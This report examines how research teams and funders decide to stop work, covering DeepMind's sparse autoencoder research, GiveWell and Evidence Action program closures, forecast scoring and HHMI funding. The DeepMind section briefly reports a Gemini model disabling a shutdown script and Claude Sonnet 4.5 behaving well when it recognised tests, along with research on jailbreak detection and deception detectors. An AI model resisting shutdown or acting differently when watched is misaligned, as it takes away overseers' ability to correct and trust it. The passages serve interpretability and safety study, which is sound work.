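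In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them. That year it also designed new types of sparse autoencoder and released Gemma Scope, an open collection of them for Google's Gemma 2 models.

The update already describes a serious difficulty in evaluating autoencoders, which is that nobody knows a language model's true features and so can't check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. The team tried training autoencoders on toy models whose workings it understood, but ran into technical problems with one kind and found the other too simple to resemble a language model. It therefore relied on indirect scores, mainly how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations from a given number of active features.

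### A test on harmful prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team ran the test and published the results in March 2025. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something useful possible. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score, and on which autoencoders might have an advantage. They chose detecting users' requests for a model's help with something harmful, even when the request included a jailbreak (wording meant to trick the model into complying).

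The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and labels the prompt harmful if the total is high enough. The competing classifiers could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. The team did not expect them to beat the probe on prompts like those in the training data, but thought they might on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

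The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, which used different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999. This score is the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

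Another experiment suggested that this was partly because the autoencoder had discarded information the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered performance by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If those figures use the same scale as the 0.999, the probe went from misranking about one pair of prompts in a thousand to about one in twenty.

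The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team found a flaw in the training data by inspecting their features, and correcting it helped the linear probe too. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could do well just by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues point out, however, that other researchers had found similar flaws with simpler methods. The team also became less confident in its original prediction, because harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might lose to a probe.

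The team then deprioritised "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs), "for the moment". It kept using autoencoders as a tool, particularly for investigating puzzling behaviour. It planned to explore other subjects, including differences between models, models trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It said it might return to fundamental SAE research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if the main problems with autoencoders became less severe. It continued to make autoencoders for others to use, releasing Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

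### How the team decided

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening, but did not think it justified the change on its own. Other studies had found that autoencoders did poorly at classifying text, removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour. Most of the successes involved narrow or artificial tasks. Any one failure might have come from a badly chosen task, but the team thought that if autoencoders were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

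This is the same reasoning as in the earlier example of a method that loses two comparisons, where the second loss removes much of the remaining doubt. It works best when the losses are independent. These were not entirely independent, because two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the main study on classifying text. The failures were still evidence against the method, but somewhat weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would have been.

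In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, says that he did not learn much in the first half of 2024. The team could try to improve its score, but did not know whether a better score made the technique more useful. The team's essay from the same month, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains that perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and that nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Foghorn's team could derive its $5 target from the price of fuel, but the DeepMind team had no comparable way to decide which reconstruction score should lead it to stop.

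The team made more progress once it began asking what it could do with the technique. Nanda says that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations when researchers did not know what was happening inside a model. Simpler methods worked better when they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The team in this report's opening example was slow to act on a decisive finding. The DeepMind team seems to have lost much of its time before it had such a finding, because it was not running tests that could produce one. Google DeepMind now thinks the team could have progressed much faster, but it is less clear that the team should have stopped sooner. If autoencoders had failed a test in early 2024, their supporters could reasonably have said that the technique was still immature, and the team did not release Gemma Scope, which it used in the harmful-intent test, until the end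 of July. After an earlier test, the team might have kept working on autoencoders but changed what it measured.

### Proxy tasks and two-week explorations

The team now tries to base its research on proxy tasks, which can be measured today and should track a goal that nobody can test yet. For example, safety researchers want to prevent future models from behaving well only when they recognise a test. Those models do not exist yet, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 already recognised tests often enough to score 0 percent on the company's measures of misalignment. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and subtracted the difference while the model was running. The rate of misalignment rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple subtraction, although the DeepMind team would have expected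 them to help with such a problem.

A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises asking beforehand whether success on the task would increase confidence in reaching the goal, and replacing the task if it stops being a good measure of progress.

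In exploratory research, it is often impossible to choose a good task at the start, so Nanda recommends a time-box, a short fixed period in which researchers can follow their curiosity. His team aims for two weeks. At the end, the researchers look for a proxy task, an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach to the problem or change topic. The team's essay also recommends stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is, and ideally discussing the results with someone outside the project. Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task should allow themselves only one extension, of fixed length.

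In one project that the team supervised, two researchers used autoencoders to study why models make things up. While exploring, they found features that seemed to be active when a model recognised the name of a person or thing. They tested this by changing the features artificially. The model then invented facts about names it didn't know, or claimed not to know the answers to easy questions, which was evidence that the features affected its behaviour.

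The team says that people can treat the two-week limit as a check-in and carry on if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. Most researchers who like a project will still have ideas after two weeks, so the conversation with an outsider may do more to stop weak projects than the deadline does. The team also accepts longer periods when experiments are slow, as in developing new model designs.

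Applied strictly, the rule would end some projects too soon. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on a vague question about the "Assistant" character that a chatbot plays. They then found a pattern of activations that seemed to correspond to the character, which led to specific tests. A two-week limit with a two-week extension might have ended the project before they found it. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue.

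Researchers can also choose the proxy task after seeing their findings, which gives them more freedom but makes the test easier to pass. If a worthless finding has a one in ten chance of passing each test, and the researchers try five independent tests, it has about a 41 percent chance of passing at least one. Writing down a prediction before each test and reporting every failure would make a lucky pass much easier to recognise.

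### Did the test measure the right thing?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent test was weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier using a few of those concepts might not work better on unfamiliar prompts. He considers a linear probe ordinary machine learning when it is used only as a classifier, and he thinks that when ordinary machine learning beats an interpretability method, people should become less confident that interpretability is needed at all.

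Marks preferred tests in which people use what they understand. In one of his own studies, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. The researchers found and removed the features related to gender, without needing data in which gender and profession were unrelated. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

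In an exchange that Marks copied beneath the March post, Nanda replied that people cared about detecting harmful intent, so losing to a probe on that task still counted against autoencoders. He would have been happy with a close second, but he thought the size of the gap showed that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. He added that members of his team disagreed about how much weight the result deserved.

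The disagreement hardly matters to someone who only wants to detect harmful prompts, because the probe works better and takes less compute. It matters more to a team choosing its next project, because if Marks is right, replacing autoencoders with another interpretability method could lead to the same disappointment. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the March post, told Marks that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly and had mostly moved to other work.

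By December the whole team had moved some way in that direction. It had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models and would use any method that worked. For example, when a Gemini model disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers first read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused by conflicting instructions, so they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority. It always complied after that, and they saw no need for a more complicated method.

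Another objection is that the test didn't measure what autoencoders do best. A linear probe can only look for a concept that someone has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder can reveal something unexpected, as it did with the features for familiar names. The team agrees, which is why it kept autoencoders as a tool. A commenter on the March post also thought they could help generate hypotheses, but said it was unclear whether they did so better than methods that don't require expensive training. Marks largely agreed with the commenter.

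*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, makes the broader criticism that comparisons with ordinary baselines favour work that beats them over work that produces understanding. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and wants part of the field to continue it. The team argues that too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, but admits it is hard to tell how many are trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

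### Evidence from other groups

Other research has strengthened the case against the scores the team relied on in early 2024. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to language models with random internal settings. These models had learned nothing, but their features seemed about as interpretable as those of trained models. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, makes the narrower claim that trained and random models get similar scores in many cases.

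Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check what autoencoders found. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were much more common than others. Four leading designs each reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71 percent of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 percent. A team that measured only reconstruction could not have distinguished the fourth design from the others.

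They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random starting values. The best of these restricted versions scored almost as well as normal ones, with 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts in a model. However, training could still turn each feature's direction in this version by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for a lot of learning. When the directions were completely fixed, one design's reconstruction score fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The experiment shows that high scores are weak evidence of meaningful features, but it doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing.

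Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In the simpler version of their artificial test, the best design recovered 99.9 percent of the features, so better designs may still solve some of the problems.

Some evidence favours autoencoders. Google DeepMind cites a study by Nguyen and others in which they seemed better than alternatives at detecting personal information, although they did worse on English-only data. One of the negative results that influenced the team was a paper that found simple baselines better than autoencoders at steering models. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a response claiming that autoencoders can outperform those baselines. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes, like autoencoders, fail when familiar concepts appear in new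 combinations.

### Whether other researchers moved

Nine months after the March post, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers were still working on autoencoders and similar methods, including people at OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate is rough because the reviewers are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry, as they explain in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). A single estimate also can't show whether the number was rising or falling.

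By then, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda. But the names in its entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so we can't reliably use the list to count the people who had changed what they worked on.

Research on autoencoders continued in 2026, and some of it addressed questions that the DeepMind team had recommended. For example, Smith and colleagues had asked whether researchers could train acceptable autoencoders with far fewer resources. In one set of experiments in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training on a small fraction of the usual data lowered a classification score only from 0.735 to 0.719. The paper also cautions that autoencoders that perform similarly may have learned different features.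 *Beyond SAEs* (2026) looks for more consistent ways to identify concepts, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies another possible source of error.

These papers show that the field did not abandon autoencoders, but they don't show how many people left or how much the post influenced them. As with DARPA's XAI program, someone could compare what the same researchers published before and after the post. Even then, it would be hard to separate the post's effect from that of other negative results published around the same time.

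Korznikov and colleagues cite the post among the negative results that made them want to test autoencoders more directly. An editor at the forum LessWrong featured it, praising it for combining negative results with an explanation of how the team's plans had changed. In the comments, a researcher recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes were very good classifiers, and that a simpler method, subtracting one group's average activations from another's, worked well for both classifying and steering. These results had appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and the researcher thought in hindsight that they should have been more prominent.

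The team also saved time by publishing results it did not consider suitable for a formal paper, in a text that still contained reminders to add missing links. Foghorn's main paper on costs, by comparison, came out more than two years after the project ended. Other teams could immediately use the DeepMind results, including the finding that several ways of training autoencoders on chat data worked about equally well. The full account of how the team now chose its projects did not come out until December.

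A prominent team's decision can also influence others more than its evidence justifies. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not consider autoencoders useless or think everyone should stop working on them. Even so, a blog post by the company Apolo mentions their decision while questioning how far mechanistic interpretability as a whole can scale. A funder who heard only that Google DeepMind had given up on autoencoders might reject a proposal to use them to discover unexpected behaviour, which is the use the team still recommends.

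## Philanthropic funders: an ended charity program, grant reviews and recorded forecasts

Unlike Google DeepMind's researchers, who could change what they worked on, a charitable funder can usually only decide whether to pay for more of someone else's work. Much of what it knows about that work comes from the people it is paying. Evidence Action, a non-profit that tries to run promising anti-poverty programs on a large scale, promises to keep testing its programs as they grow. "If we find that they're not having impact," Karen Levy of Evidence Action said in a radio report carried by WJCT (2019), "then we'll shut it down." By then Evidence Action had stopped raising money for No Lean Season, which lent poor families in Bangladesh enough for one person to travel and find work.

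### A $12 loan

In the weeks before the main harvest in northern Bangladesh, farm wages are low, food prices are high, and many landless families skip meals. One of the men can often earn money elsewhere, but the family can't afford the bus fare. In 2008 researchers offered some households a small loan or grant for the trip. The offer raised the share that sent someone away to work from 36 to 58 percent, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale*. The families who benefited ate 550 to 700 more calories per person per day, about one extra meal.

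A second successful trial followed in 2014. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that migration rose by about 25 percentage points in villages where few eligible households got the offer, and by 40 points where most did. An unpublished trial in 2013 had failed, possibly because of political violence that year.

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors based on how much good it thinks each dollar does, was involved almost from the start. It approached Evidence Action in late 2013 because it wanted more charities to recommend, according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with GiveWell, then gave about $3 million to test and expand promising programs, mostly No Lean Season. In November 2017, while the largest trial so far was still running, GiveWell named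 No Lean Season one of its nine top charities, estimating that it was about five times as cost-effective as giving poor people cash. Good Ventures gave another $11.5 million because of that recommendation.

### Eleven months from result to closure

In 2017 the program offered loans to 158,155 households, almost ten times as many as the year before. Researchers chose at random which branches of Evidence Action's local partner, a microfinance organisation, would offer the loans. The migration rate was only 4 percentage points higher where loans were available, a difference that could easily have been due to chance, and the researchers found no significant effect on income or consumption.

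The lean season ended in December 2017, and Evidence Action began discussing preliminary results with GiveWell the following July. Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2018) set them out on 11 September in *NLS 2017 Summary of Results*. GiveWell had assumed that the program would cause 80 percent as much extra migration as in the best villages of the 2014 trial. It reduced this to 40 percent, which halved its cost-effectiveness estimate, and took the program off that year's list. Evidence Action agreed and stopped raising money in November 2018, when the program still had enough money for more than two years.

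Meanwhile, Evidence Action tried to repair the program. The researchers suspected that loan officers, who had targets for the number of loans, had focused on men who would have travelled anyway. For the 2018 season, which began only about two months after the first discussions with GiveWell, the program dropped the targets and went back to lending only to families who had missed meals. The researchers ran another large trial.

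They were still collecting data in February 2019, when Evidence Action learned of allegations of bribery connected with the program's government approval. It ended its contract with the local partner, and an outside investigation could not confirm the allegations. In June, Evidence Action announced that it would close the program, 11 months after it first discussed the poor results with GiveWell and 18 months after the end of the season those results covered.

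Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* attributes the closure to the 2017 result and the loss of the partner. Finding another partner and rebuilding might have taken one to two years, and Evidence Action thought it could do more good by spending that time elsewhere. It did not claim that migration loans don't work. It also disclosed that a staff member had broken its rules by making a payment of about $400, and that five people from participating households had died in an accident at a brick kiln, though it said the accident had not influenced the decision. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* adds that losing the partner was the deciding factor and the reason Evidence Action did not wait for the new trial's results.

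So Evidence Action did not exactly keep its promise to shut down a program that had no impact. It tried again after one bad result, which was reasonable after two good ones, but it had not specified in its promise how many bad results would be enough to end the program. If the partner had stayed, the program would probably have continued at least until the results of the second trial came in.

### What the last trial found

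Mitchell and colleagues later reported that the 2018 loans raised migration by 12 percentage points in the districts of the early trials, where the repair had apparently helped, and not at all in the new districts. But GiveWell's reduced assumption of 40 percent works out at about 16 points, so the program did worse than the estimate that had already led GiveWell to stop recommending it. The decision to close early therefore doesn't look like a false stop, although a third attempt might have gone better, since only just over half of the households that should have had an offer in 2018 remembered getting one.

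A funder relying on the partner's records of loans and journeys would have thought the program was working as well in 2018 as in 2008, because in both years about 41 percent of eligible households took a loan and sent someone away to work. The researchers could tell that many of the 2018 travellers would have gone even without a loan only because they had also surveyed villages where nobody was offering one.

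### Looking back at old grants

GiveWell cannot run a trial for every grant. In 2025 it began publishing retrospectives that it calls lookbacks. According to GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), its staff interview the grantee and outsiders two or three years after making a grant, examine records of what the program cost and how many people it reached, and update their view of the research. They then redo the original cost-effectiveness calculation with the new figures and compare the result with the original.

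The first lookback covered $17 million for New Incentives, which pays small sums to people in northern Nigeria who bring children to be vaccinated. GiveWell had expected the grant to prevent about 4,300 deaths and now thinks the number was about 7,900, mainly because each child cost about $20 to enrol instead of $40. The other covered a $7.5 million grant to Helen Keller Intl for giving vitamin A to young children in five Nigerian states. GiveWell thinks the $5.5 million spent in the first two years will prevent about 450 deaths, instead of the 2,200 it had expected. New data suggested that fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and that more of them would have received the supplements anyway. The cost per death prevented was about $2,200 for New Incentives and about $12,200 for Helen Keller.

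GiveWell calculated these deaths from costs, enrolment and earlier studies rather than counting them, so a mistake in the calculation can go unnoticed in the review. Twelve days after publishing, GiveWell found that it had wrongly credited its whole $120 million of funding for New Incentives with preventing about 27,000 deaths. The corrected figure was about 45,000. GiveWell also decided that including money not yet spent had been misleading, and limited the comparison to the first $17 million.

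These two lookbacks probably redirected little money. GiveWell had already directed more than $120 million to New Incentives before it published its review of the first $17 million. Helen Keller had pulled out of two states because of GiveWell's 2022 estimates, three years before the lookback. GiveWell continued to rank Helen Keller's vitamin A program among the best it had found. The lookback did show that coverage later fell in the states Helen Keller left, perhaps partly because it left quickly and nobody had planned how local governments would take over. Before making a grant, GiveWell now wants to know how the grantee would leave.

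In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Alex Cohen, whose team led the reviews, recalled that the first New Incentives grant had been close to GiveWell's minimum for funding. If GiveWell's estimate had been slightly lower, it might have rejected a program that turned out twice as good as expected. A lookback could not have revealed that mistake, because GiveWell only looks back at grants it made.

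### The chlorine dispensers

GiveWell stopped funding one program after finding that far fewer people had benefited than it expected. In January 2022 it recommended up to $64.7 million for another Evidence Action program, which puts chlorine dispensers for treating drinking water beside wells and other water sources in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, Evidence Action installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as planned, and kept slightly more in operation than it had projected. But only about a third as many people were using them as GiveWell had estimated.

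GiveWell found this out partly by luck, because it was helping to pay for a separate study of water treatment in Kenya that included some of the same villages. GiveWell reports that in March 2024 the study's researchers and Evidence Action shared a comparison showing much less chlorine in people's water than Evidence Action's routine checks had found. The measurements came from 2019 to 2021, so some of the evidence existed before GiveWell made the grant. The two sets of data were hard to compare, partly because of the pandemic, and GiveWell paid for independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi before deciding. GiveWell now attributes most of the gap to staff not following the written procedure for the routine checks, for example in choosing which households to visit.

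By June 2026 GiveWell had decided not to renew the funding. Evidence Action's *Following the Evidence Even When It’s Hard* announces that the organization will leave Malawi, cut its reach in Uganda to 55 percent, and spend 24 months on the change so that governments can take over where possible. Evidence Action had already decided to phase out about 56 percent of its dispensers in Kenya. The whole process, from the first comparison to the last handover, will have taken about four years. Much of the final two years benefits the people who drink the water, so a funder that wanted to move its money sooner would have to save time before then, by noticing the problem earlier or checking it faster.

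### Forecasts that nobody scored

A lookback is more convincing if the funder wrote down what it expected at the time. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began recording the probabilities behind its decisions in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. For example, someone recommending a grant might write that the grantee has a 70 percent chance of hiring three researchers within a year. Staff can later mark the prediction true or false.

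By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions. Coefficient Giving found them reasonably well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70 percent confidence, for example, came true about 70 percent of the time. However, predictions made with at least 90 percent confidence came true less often than staff expected. About half of the predictions were for no more than two years ahead, and only 13 percent were for four years or more ahead.

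The analysis also gives a Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50 percent scores 0.250. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. Someone who gave every prediction a 68 percent chance and was right 68 percent of the time would score almost exactly the same. Staff mostly judged accurately how much they knew, but they were not very good at telling which events would happen.

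Open Philanthropy had also scored only 743, or 55 percent, of the 1,345 predictions that were ready to be scored. It expected to score many of the others when the relevant grants came up for renewal. Predictions about grants that never come up for renewal may never be scored, and those grants may well include more than their share of disappointments. For example, if staff had given all 1,345 predictions a 70 percent chance, and 70 percent of the scored ones came true but only half of the others did, the true rate would be 61 percent and staff would be overconfident without knowing it.

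The scores do not seem to have decided any renewals. In an online discussion, a staff member was unsure how the forecasts affected grants, but thought that decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence among others. Open Philanthropy had started showing staff their own accuracy, hoping they would find it useful. GiveWell had a similar backlog when it first reviewed its forecasts as a group. Of the 660 it made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results, and GiveWell concluded that it still had a lot of work to do before the exercise was useful.

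### From a record to a decision

In a lookback, a funder compares a grant's results with its forecast. Neither the forecast nor the lookback requires the funder to act, so it can forecast well, review its grants honestly and still renew every one. To turn a forecast into a kill criterion, the funder would need to add a test, a date and a consequence. For example, GiveWell had expected about half of the people near a dispenser to use it. In January 2022 it could have written, "We will not renew unless an independent survey finds at least 30 percent using them by the end of 2023." Someone would then have had to commission the survey about two years sooner, without waiting for an unrelated study to suggest a problem.

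No Lean Season lost its recommendation faster, about four months after GiveWell first discussed the bad result. The trial was designed to answer the question that mattered, and GiveWell had to decide whether to keep the program on its list of top charities before publishing the list towards the end of the year. The annual list works as a portfolio review, as ARIA's new annual evaluation is meant to, but it adds pressure because donors can see the result.

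The list also made it easier to move the money. GiveWell redirected what remained of its donors' money to Deworm the World, an Evidence Action program that was still a top charity. To keep the program from receiving more than GiveWell thought it needed, GiveWell planned to recommend that Good Ventures reduce its next grant there by the same amount. In effect, this made the leftover money available for whatever GiveWell considered best. By contrast, the £18 million that ARIA saved by cancelling its call stayed within the same program.

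All of this is easier when people agree on what a program is for. Researchers can count malaria deaths, at least roughly. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* describes a study in the Democratic Republic of Congo that compared children born just before and just after bed nets arrived in their province. The study found that the nets reduced the risk of death by about 25 percent, close to what GiveWell had assumed when it funded them.

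GiveWell has more trouble judging the effect of grants that pay for advice. It gave $13 million to Results for Development, which helped Tanzania's government supply clinics with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The share of clinics with the drug in stock rose from about 48 to 90 percent, but the government had wanted to increase supply anyway. The reviewers found that the supply of medicines the grant did not cover had risen more slowly, which is some evidence that the advice helped.

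Grants for AI safety research are even harder to judge, because they rarely have an agreed measure of success and there may be nothing like the other medicines to compare them with. A funder can check whether a team published its results or an AI company adopted its method, but two reviewers who agree on those facts could still disagree about whether the grant made a dangerous AI system less likely.

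## Howard Hughes investigators: the evidence for patience

GiveWell could stop recommending No Lean Season within months of seeing a bad result because a trial had measured what GiveWell wanted to know. Basic research seldom offers such a test. A good idea may produce nothing for years, so a funder that checks often may end the work too soon, and scientists who expect frequent checks may choose safer projects from the start.

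The best evidence for this argument comes from comparing biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American non-profit, with those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a much larger US government funder. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) found in *Incentives and Creativity* that scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s went on to publish many more highly cited papers than similar scientists who depended on NIH grants.

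### Long terms and slow exits

HHMI pays the salaries and research budgets of established scientists, who keep their laboratories at their universities. Each scientist receives about $11 million over a seven-year term, according to Montanari (2024), *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program*. HHMI can renew the term indefinitely. HHMI chooses people rather than projects, so investigators can drop an approach that isn't working and move the money to another.

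The scientists in the study had first terms of three, five or seven years, depending on their academic rank. They considered the first review rather lax and thought the reviewers mainly wanted to see that scientists had taken on new and uncertain projects. The records support this view, since scientists who had published more in their first term were no more likely to pass the first review, while those who had published more in their second term were more likely to pass the second.

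HHMI still ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 percent of the rest at the second, so about 39 percent of the scientists had lost their appointments after two reviews. ARPA-E cancelled a much smaller share of its projects, 6 to 11 percent, but HHMI took far longer and waited for the end of a term.

Scientists who fail a review keep their full salary and laboratory budget for two more years while they look for other money, according to HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*. Those who have passed at least two reviews can instead ask to skip the next one and leave after a phase-out of up to five years, but they can't change their minds afterwards. An eligible scientist who expects to fail can therefore choose a phase-out of up to five years over a review that might leave only two, and HHMI doesn't have to force them out.

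The usual NIH grant, the R01, pays for a particular project. In 2007 it averaged $225,000 a year, excluding university overheads, and typically lasted three to five years. Applicants had to plan their experiments far ahead, and reviewers often wanted preliminary results before they would support a project. If the NIH did not renew a grant, the money stopped.

### The comparison with prize winners

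HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing very well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would be misleading. The ideal comparison group would be the candidates HHMI narrowly rejected, but Azoulay and colleagues had no list of them. Instead, they compared the 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes at the start of their careers and still needed outside grants, especially from the NIH.

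They removed 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, which left 417. They then gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier papers and grants made them look like HHMI candidates, and compared how much each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

By this method, HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent. The increase was 55 percent for papers among the most cited 5 percent, and 97 percent for those among the most cited 1 percent. The last figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 23 to 215 percent, and a simpler version of the calculation gives 44 percent. But every version shows a larger increase in the most cited papers than in papers overall. HHMI investigators also moved further from their earlier subjects, judging by the keywords attached to their papers.

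If HHMI investigators were taking more risks, they should also have failed more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked lower for citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. HHMI investigators had 31 to 41 percent more flops than the prize winners, depending on the method. But people who publish more papers will also publish more bad ones, which weakens this as evidence of risk-taking. When the researchers weighted the prize winners to resemble HHMI investigators, the investigators had 31 to 37 percent more flops but also about 25 percent more papers, so the share of their papers that flopped was only slightly higher.

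The timing of the gains matters more for deciding how often to review research. The two groups' output stayed close for three years after the appointments, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that evaluated the program after three years would have found no benefit, and might reasonably have cancelled it.

### Money, students and selection

HHMI investigators also had more money than scientists on NIH grants, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues reply that this may be the wrong measure, because if really original ideas are scarce, doubling a laboratory's budget won't double how many it has. But a funder with a fixed budget must choose between one generous appointment and several ordinary grants, and the study does not show which would produce more.

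HHMI laboratories may also have attracted better students. HHMI investigators each trained an average of about 1.1 scientists who later won one of the early-career prizes, compared with 0.2 for prize winners in the comparison group. Those students presumably wrote some of the highly cited papers.

HHMI's judges may also be good at recognising people who are about to do something new. Azoulay and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they point out that similar judges award the early-career prizes and the two groups' work was about equally novel before the appointments. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist without HHMI funding, complained to Montanari that the vast majority of investigators had trained in another investigator's laboratory. If that was also true in the 1990s, the investigators may have had contacts and advice that do not appear in a record of papers and grants.

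Even if HHMI caused the whole improvement, nobody can tell how much of it came from patience, because HHMI offered long terms, freedom, money and expert feedback together. HHMI could find out by giving new investigators the same annual budget and randomly assigning them first terms of four or seven years. The different term lengths in the 1990s don't answer the question, because HHMI gave them to scientists at different stages of their careers.

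### Why early failure has to be safe

Gustavo Manso, one of the study's authors, had already worked out in theory why patience might help. In the model in Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, a worker has two periods and can use a standard method, try a new one, or do very little. The standard method succeeds with a known probability p. The new one has a lower chance of succeeding the first time, q, but if it does succeed, its chance the next time rises to s, which is higher than p. A sensible worker tries the new method once, keeps it if it succeeds, and otherwise goes back to the standard one. On average this produces more successes than using the standard method twice if

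q > p/(1 + s − p)

Suppose the standard method works half the time, and the new one is equally likely to be a method that works 80 percent of the time or one that never works. The new method then has a 40 percent chance of succeeding the first time and, after one success, an 80 percent chance of succeeding again. By the formula, it is worth trying if its first chance is above about 38 percent, so it just qualifies. Trying it produces an average of 1.02 successes over the two periods, compared with 1 for the standard method.

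Now suppose the employer pays for each success but fires anyone who fails in the first period. A worker who uses the standard method can expect 0.75 successes before leaving, compared with 0.72 for one who tries the new method. The threat of dismissal makes the standard method better for the worker, although the new one is still better for the employer. If the employer instead fires nobody and pays only for success in the second period, the worker can expect 0.62 paid successes from the new method and 0.5 from the standard one.

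Manso concludes that an employer who wants exploration should tolerate early failure and reward success later. In some cases the employer should even reward early failure, because a worker who fails is more likely to have tried something new. The employer also has to commit to this in advance, because after a failure it may do better by replacing the worker, and workers who expect that will avoid trying new things. This is a serious objection to letting managers cancel any project that looks weak, as DARPA and ARPA-E do.

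The theory does not always favour patience, because the threat of dismissal also discourages slacking. Patience helps when a researcher is more tempted to play safe than to slack. Manso also finds that workers need prompt feedback to explore efficiently, because they cannot abandon a failed method until they know it has failed.

### A lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso tested these ideas with a computer game in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Players ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a fairly profitable strategy in the business district and said he had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so a player who moved there was likely to lose money at first.

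Of the players who received a fixed wage, 60 percent finished at the school. Only 40 percent of those who received half their profits in every round did, compared with 80 percent of those who received nothing for the first ten rounds and half their profits from the last ten. Players on the fixed wage had no reason to fear a bad round either, but they kept fewer notes on what they had tried.

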